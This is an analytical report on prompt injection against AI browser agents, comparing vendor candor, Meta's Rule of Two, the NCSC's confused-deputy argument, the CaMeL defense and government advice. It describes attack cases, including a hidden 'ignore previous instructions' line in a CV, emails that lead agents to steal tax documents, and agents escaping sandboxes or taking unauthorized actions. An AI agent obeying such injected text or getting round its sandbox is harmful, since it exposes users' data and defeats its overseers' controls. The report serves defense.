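Meta based its Rule of Two partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, which concerns data theft. The rule covers more than data theft because its property C includes making changes. For example, an email that tricks an agent into deleting a folder steals no data, but the attack still requires the agent to have all three of Meta's properties.

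An Atlas agent reading a signed-in user's email had all three:

| Property | In the user's mailbox | How a developer could remove or restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone can send the user a message | Show the agent only messages from trusted senders |
| B | The agent can search private mail | Keep the agent out of the account, as logged-out mode did |
| C | The agent can send and delete messages, and open web addresses | Let it send only to trusted recipients, or after the user approves the draft |

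Each restriction would stop the theft of the tax documents but has a drawback. Limiting the agent to trusted senders would exclude most of the messages people want help with, and an attacker who had taken over a friend's account could still get through. Keeping the agent out of the mailbox would make it useless for email. The remaining option is to require approval of each message, which is roughly what Microsoft did in Outlook.

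When an agent needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Altman's remark that users could watch Atlas's agent "or you don't have to" is hard to reconcile with this rule, at least for email. OpenAI designed its agents to ask before sending a message, but it's unclear whether this satisfies Meta's condition without evidence that a misled agent would still ask. The approvals would also have to cover visits to unfamiliar web addresses.

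An agent can move between permitted combinations during a session if the order is safe. In Meta's example, the agent first does research on the open web without private data. It then gains access to internal systems but loses the ability to communicate. Hostile text from the web may still be in the model's input, but the agent cannot send out what it finds. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode later relied on a similar restriction.

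Meta acknowledged that an agent following the rule can still give the user false information, and that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading it. It also expected problems with agents that work in the background, where nobody is available to approve their actions. It hoped that AI could eventually supervise these agents, though that would bring back some of the uncertainty the rule avoids.

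### How OpenAI's candor compares

OpenAI was about as candid as its rivals. Microsoft had conceded in July that some attacks would succeed. OpenAI's Stuckey called the problem unsolved on 22 October, and Meta did so nine days later. In December, OpenAI went further than Meta or Google by suggesting that the problem would probably never go away completely, though Microsoft had implied something similar with the word "inherent".

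At launch, OpenAI was more open about the risk than Google. OpenAI warned on its Atlas page that hidden instructions could lead the agent to steal data, while Google's page for auto browse had no comparable warning. Brave was franker than either, calling the whole category of agents dangerous in the announcement of its own. OpenAI was no more open about test results than these five companies were in their 2025 statements about their agents, and it was less open than Anthropic, which published attack rates.

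The companies differed more in how cautiously they released their agents. At the end of 2025, Brave and Microsoft still required users to find and turn on a setting before using their agents, and Google did not release auto browse until a month later. OpenAI already let paying subscribers use an agent in their signed-in accounts. Of the other five, only Perplexity had gone further, by making Comet free to everyone.

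## What security agencies and analysts advised

On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's argument that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. The NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and had no AI browser to promote. David C explained his reasoning at length, while OpenAI gave little argument for the similar conclusion it reached two weeks later. He also concluded that an organization that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the job without a language model.

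### Why SQL injection has a fix

David C wrote for security professionals. He had seen many of them treat prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection, and he considers the comparison dangerous because it leads them to expect the same kind of fix.

SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose a shop's website asks for a customer's name and pastes it into a query such as `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Ana'`. An attacker can type `x' OR 'a'='a` instead of a name. The quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since "a" always equals "a", the query returns every customer's orders.

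With a parameterized query, the program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database interprets the command before it fills in the placeholder, so it searches for a customer named `x' OR 'a'='a` and finds no match. The programmer doesn't have to anticipate or recognize the attack.

Engineers have dealt with other old attacks in a similar way. David C mentions ARM processors that tag memory with its purpose and enforce the tags, which helps against attacks that insert code as data. In each case, engineers can enforce the distinction between instructions and data because the computer processes them differently.

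A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, because it reads everything as one stream of tokens. Developers can try to detect attacks, train the model to prioritize real instructions, or mark which text is data. David C describes all of these as attempts to "overlay" the distinction on a technology that inherently lacks it.

CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), published six days earlier by Austria's computer emergency response team, treats language models as a new case of the old problem of computers mistaking data for code. That describes the attack fairly, but David C is concerned that people who recognize the old problem will also expect this one to be solved as the old one was.

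### The CV with hidden text

In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to check whether each CV meets a job's requirements. The software puts the recruiter's instruction and the CV into one prompt. One candidate has hidden text in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

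A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" would catch this candidate but miss one who worded it differently, and David C notes that there are infinitely many ways to reword it. The candidate may not need a command at all. The hidden text could falsely claim that the hiring manager has already shortlisted them, like the invented approval in the travel-refund example.

The harm depends on what else the software can do. If it only produces scores, the recruiter may waste an hour on an unsuitable candidate, and a better one may miss out. If it can also search the other applications and send email, the hidden text could get it to leak other applicants' personal details. The recruiter's developers can prevent the leak with ordinary code that gives the model one CV at a time and no way to send anything. They can't write a similar rule to make the score reliable, because judging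 the CV is the job they gave the model.

### An "inherently confusable deputy"

David C suggests that developers stop thinking of prompt injection as code injection and think of the model as a confused deputy. "Confused deputy" is an older term for a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf.

In the textbook example, several people share a computer. A compiler, which turns source code into working software, has permission to write to the computer's billing file, but ordinary users don't. One user tells the compiler to save its output to the billing file. The compiler does so without checking whose authority it is using, and wipes out bills that the user couldn't have erased directly.

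Engineers can fix the compiler by making it check the user's permissions, instead of its own, before writing to a file the user has named. This works because the compiler can identify which user made the request. A language model reading an inbox can't reliably distinguish the user's request from a sentence in somebody's email, as Ye and colleagues' experiments on role confusion showed. David C therefore calls the model "inherently confusable" and concludes that developers can only make attacks less likely or less harmful.

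He states this conclusion with varying confidence. He writes in one passage that it is "very possible" that attacks may never be totally mitigated, in another that there is "a good chance" of this, and in a third that the risk "can't be mitigated". His argument supports the first two versions better than the third.

### His advice to developers

David C tells developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use. He says their main protection should be deterministic safeguards on what the system can do. He also recommends training developers, since even experienced ones often don't understand prompt injection. Finally, he recommends techniques that make attacks harder, such as marking outside text.

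He advises organizations to log enough to notice an attack in progress, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. An attacker will probably need several tries, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early warning. This advice suits a company that runs its own system better than one whose staff use a consumer product such as Atlas, because only the product's vendor could notice an attacker's failed attempts.

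Buyers should be wary of any seller who claims a product can "stop" prompt injection, and look for sellers who understand how their product reduces the risk. If an organization can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be wrong for the task. A recruiter could probably accept an occasional undeserved interview, but a bank probably couldn't accept wrongly released payments from a model that acts on customers' emails.

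David C worries that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites and few sites had protected themselves. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. After a decade of breaches, better defaults made the attack rare. Companies that are now building language models into most of their software have no equivalent of the parameterized query.

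### What the privilege rule would forbid

One of David C's recommendations is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The idea came out of a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. It applies the compiler's fix to language models and doesn't require the model to tell whether the text is an attack.

A stranger who emails a user can show them text, but can't search their mailbox, delete their messages or send email in their name. Under the rule, an agent that has read the stranger's message can't do those things either. If the agent has read messages from several people, it may do only what each of them is allowed to do.

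| The user's request | What the agent reads | What a strict version of the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| Send Ben a message that the user has dictated | Only the user's words | The whole task |
| Summarize the unread email | Messages from strangers | A summary, if the agent reads each message separately and can only show text to the user |
| Answer the overnight email | Messages from strangers | Suggested replies, which the user must send |
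| Find last year's tax return and send it to the accountant who asked for it | The accountant's message | Nothing after the agent opens the message, because the accountant can't search the mailbox |
| Order the ingredients for a recipe | A stranger's blog | A shopping list, but no purchase from the user's account |

In the second row, the agent has to read emails separately because one sender has no right to see another's message. If it read the whole inbox at once, an attacker's email could influence what it did with a private one.

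The rule would stop the theft of the tax documents, but it would also stop most of what OpenAI advertised for agent mode, including the grocery order on the launch page. According to The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". David C calls it "attractively simple" but draws the more modest lesson that a model processing email from random outsiders shouldn't have access to privileged tools. Even that would rule out a lot for a browser agent in a signed-in mailbox, since sending and deleting email are privileged actions.

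### From no separation to no solution

David C bases his forecast about attacks on a fact about current language models, but that fact doesn't prove the forecast. Someone might design a model that keeps a dependable record of who wrote each word, though it would still need a way to determine whether the text was trustworthy.

A system can also lack a built-in separation between instructions and data and still rarely make mistakes. People take in orders and quotations through the same senses, yet a proofreader who reads "stop reading and go home" in a manuscript keeps working. Further training could make models similarly dependable, and the attack rates that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 showed considerable progress toward that. David C could accept this and keep his conclusion, because he is asking for a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection.

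A more serious gap in the argument is that a vulnerable model doesn't have to make the whole system vulnerable. If developers build the separation into the software around the model, an attacker may fool the model and gain nothing. David C knows this and recommends two 2025 papers on such designs.

### CaMeL and its price

The first of those papers, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, introduced CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". It develops an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that extends the design, explains how it works:

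1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and operates the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an email or a web page, a second model reads the text and extracts it. This model can't give the planner instructions.
4. The interpreter tags each extracted value with where it came from and who may read it.
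5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the values and their tags against written policies, then allows or denies the action.

In the unread-email example, the planner would write a program that fetches the messages, has the second model summarize each one, and shows the user the results. The program has no step for sending email, so the attacker's instruction to forward tax documents can't be carried out, even if it fools the second model.

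The tags matter when the program sends something. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a confidential report to the address in Ben's latest email. An attacker who forges that email can supply a different address without changing the program. But the report's tag lists who may read it, and if the attacker isn't on the list, the interpreter blocks the email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an attack that CaMeL can block, and reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for agents.

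CaMeL is the best available example of a defense that can guarantee some security even while models can still be confused, though its guarantees depend on good policies. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its performance on ordinary tasks as comparable to that of undefended agents, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss in performance "comparatively modest" and likely to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. But the loss can be large with a weaker model. In *AutoDojo* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of ordinary tasks without a defense and only 28.1% with CaMeL. CaMeL also cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 50.4% to 0.3%.

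Writing the policies is also hard. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. Some imitate the markers that separate items, so the second model extracts the wrong value. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defense and 25.0% of the time with CaMeL's two models but no data tracking. Adding ordinary tracking lowered the rate only to 23.1%. A strict version reduced it to zero by also tracking indirect influence, as when an untrusted value determines which step the program takes next. The researchers add that complete policies are much harder to define in real use than in a test. A company would have to specify in advance who may receive which documents.

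Browser agents also pose a difficulty because they usually have to see an unfamiliar web page to know what to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that the guarantee that outside text can't derail a task holds only if the second model has no control over which steps the program takes. The planner therefore has to choose the steps before either model reads the page. It can prepare for situations it expects, but not much for a task like "reply to the emails that came in overnight", where the right action depends on what the emails ask for.

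CaMeL would not solve the recruiter's problem either, because the second model would still read the CV and return a score, and the hidden text could still raise that score. The design is better at protecting what the system does with an answer than at preventing hidden text from changing the answer.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) says companies can use CaMeL around a model they have bought, because it needs no access to the model's internals. The paper's criticism is that even restricted Python has features that make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

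The second paper David C recommends, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), describes several ways to build agents with "provable resistance to prompt injection". They all work by preventing the agent from doing arbitrary tasks. The paper says general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while they and their defenses depend on current language models (quoted in cusy's *Design patterns for the securing of LLM agents*).

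David C's conclusion is too strong for an agent that does a few well-defined jobs, but about right for a general browser agent, which people want because it can do almost anything on almost any site. OpenAI's December forecast was about general browser agents.

### Germany's earlier warning

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) described these attacks as an intrinsic vulnerability of applications with built-in language models in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), more than two years before David C published the same premise. Slides by Dominicus, *Indirect prompt injections in KI-basierten Apps*, summarize the BSI's reasoning. People use text both to inform and to command, and language models bring this ambiguity into computing, so attacks are fundamentally difficult to prevent.

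The BSI followed this in November 2025 with a guide for developers and IT managers, using the broader term "evasion attacks". It told them there was "no single bullet proof solution", according to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. Paganini (2025) also covers the guide in *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*.

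According to ayedo's *BSI*, a company blog post, the agency suggested three baseline measures: giving the model as few privileges as possible, labeling data and actions, and structuring prompts. Only the first limits the damage if an injection succeeds anyway, and David C recommended something similar a month later.

The BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, published joint principles in May 2026. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) recommends limited access rights and human supervision of critical decisions. "Zero trust" is an established security approach in which software checks every request, even those from inside the network.

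### Six agencies on AI agents

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the US National Security Agency published the most detailed official advice on 1 May 2026, with the NCSC and agencies in Australia, Canada and New Zealand (CISA, 2026). Their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It also suggests checking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all before giving it to an agent.

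The agencies treat prompt injection as one of many risks, along with badly chosen permissions, agents that misread their goals and logs that nobody can interpret. In one of their scenarios, a purchasing department's agent becomes a "confused deputy". To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent relies on, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

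Two of their recommendations apply directly to OpenAI's products, although the agencies don't name any. The first is that the people who design or run a system, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. OpenAI's agents leave much of that decision to the model. A fixed rule that every outgoing email needs approval would fit the agencies' advice better.

The second recommendation is to check permissions each time the agent uses them, because an attacker can exploit an old approval. In OpenAI's cloud browser, for example, a user's approval of a mail service also covers every message that arrives later.

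The agencies wrote for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies, not private individuals. Still, most people's inboxes would count as sensitive. By this standard, an organization shouldn't have let an Atlas agent work in an employee's signed-in email, even if the employee agreed to supervise it.

The NSA and CISA signed this advice. NIST, the US standards institute, didn't, though the six agencies refer readers to its AI Risk Management Framework and its guidance on zero trust. NIST has contributed more to measurement, as in its AI center's work on the public competition to hijack agents. That work helps an organization estimate how often attacks succeed, but the organization still has to decide what rate it can accept.

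### Whether any agency changed its view

In 2023, the NCSC suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). By December 2025, the NCSC's technical director was warning colleagues against that comparison.

David C gave a better explanation for the NCSC's practical advice, but the advice itself changed much less. Silicon UK reported an earlier NCSC warning that no failsafe measure would remove the risk and that organizations should take care before putting a language model into a high-risk system.

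In 2026, the NCSC focused more on how to use agents than on whether to use them. Its own guidance in May encouraged "responsible, thoughtful, and scalable adoption" and told organizations to start small, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. It also set a minimum standard, quoted in Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, that an agent isn't ready for deployment if the organization can't "understand, monitor or contain" its actions. This guidance is compatible with the six agencies' limit to low-risk tasks, though it could easily leave a manager more enthusiastic about agents than the agencies' document would.

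The NCSC published further interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorized. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency told organizations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model. This advice makes sense even after Opus 5's perfect result in Anthropic's browser test, because an organization's attackers may not resemble Anthropic's red-teamers.

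The August advice also includes signed-in sessions in an agent's "blast radius", meaning everything it could damage. If the agent runs in someone's everyday Chrome profile, the blast radius could include every account they are signed in to.

The NCSC warned that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them and escape from a sandbox, which complicates David C's preference for deterministic safeguards. Ariel Fogel of OWASP had described related problems in June, Poireault reports. In some attacks, a list of permitted commands had made the attacker's work easier because the agent already had approval for the commands it needed. In others, the agent's output had redefined the limits of its sandbox. A fixed rule holds however an attacker manipulates the model, but only if the developers chose the right rule and the agent can't edit it.

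### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

Security agencies mostly advised organizations on how to limit agents. In December 2025, the research and advisory company Gartner went further in a report called *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. Thurrott's *Gartner* quotes the report's instruction that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* describes the block as lasting until organizations can adequately manage the risks.

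Gartner's main criticism was that the browsers' default settings "prioritize user experience over security". It listed indirect prompt injection among its concerns, but solving that would leave several others. Agents might reason badly, buy the wrong thing for the company, or give away passwords on a phishing site, and employees might have the browser complete their compulsory security training.

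AllMind's summary adds that Gartner thought it unlikely anyone would eliminate the risks, and that cautious organizations might need to keep the block for a long time. *Gartner* (2025), a notice from the University of Hong Kong, also mentions risk assessments and strict policies, so Gartner did have advice for organizations that weren't going to block everything.

This was reasonable advice for many companies at the time. Employees already had a working browser, so a block caused little disruption. OpenAI itself advised organizations to keep confidential data out of Atlas.

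Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the security company Wiz, thought that browser agents didn't yet offer enough benefit in everyday use to justify their risk. This is a weaker claim than Gartner's instruction, and it can change as agents improve. As a hypothetical example, if an agent saves someone $20 worth of time a month and a successful attack would cost them $10,000, using it is worthwhile only if the chance of a successful attack is below 0.2% a month. This shows why a slow agent that fills shopping carts was hard to justify in a signed-in browser, and why a much more capable one might be worth the risk.

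### The case against a blanket block

A company can block software only if it knows that people are using it. Chrisi Baetz, a security adviser quoted by Assured Intelligence (2026), says many organizations struggle even to identify where they use AI, and that browser agents often bypass formal security reviews. An employee who finds an agent useful may switch to a personal laptop, where the company has no logs and no control over settings. AllMind reports that security practitioners called blanket bans unsustainable and preferred to assess the AI service behind each browser. AllMind doesn't name the practitioners, but earlier bans on popular software raised similar concerns.

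Blocking the whole category also ignores the differences between uses that most affect the risk. An agent that compares public product pages while logged out has access to far less than one that answers a finance director's email. David C's privilege rule would allow much of the first job and almost none of the second. A company that blocked both would give up a fairly safe use to prevent a dangerous one, when it could instead prohibit agents in signed-in accounts and permit them elsewhere. The best argument for Gartner's advice is that this narrower rule is harder to enforce, and in December 2025 some of the products gave administrators few tools for enforcing it.

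Gartner's category has also become harder to define. It fit Atlas and Comet, which were separate programs that a security team could refuse to install. By late 2026, Atlas was gone, and a team that wanted to keep agents out of signed-in accounts had to deal with OpenAI's three replacements for it and an agent that Google had built into Chrome.
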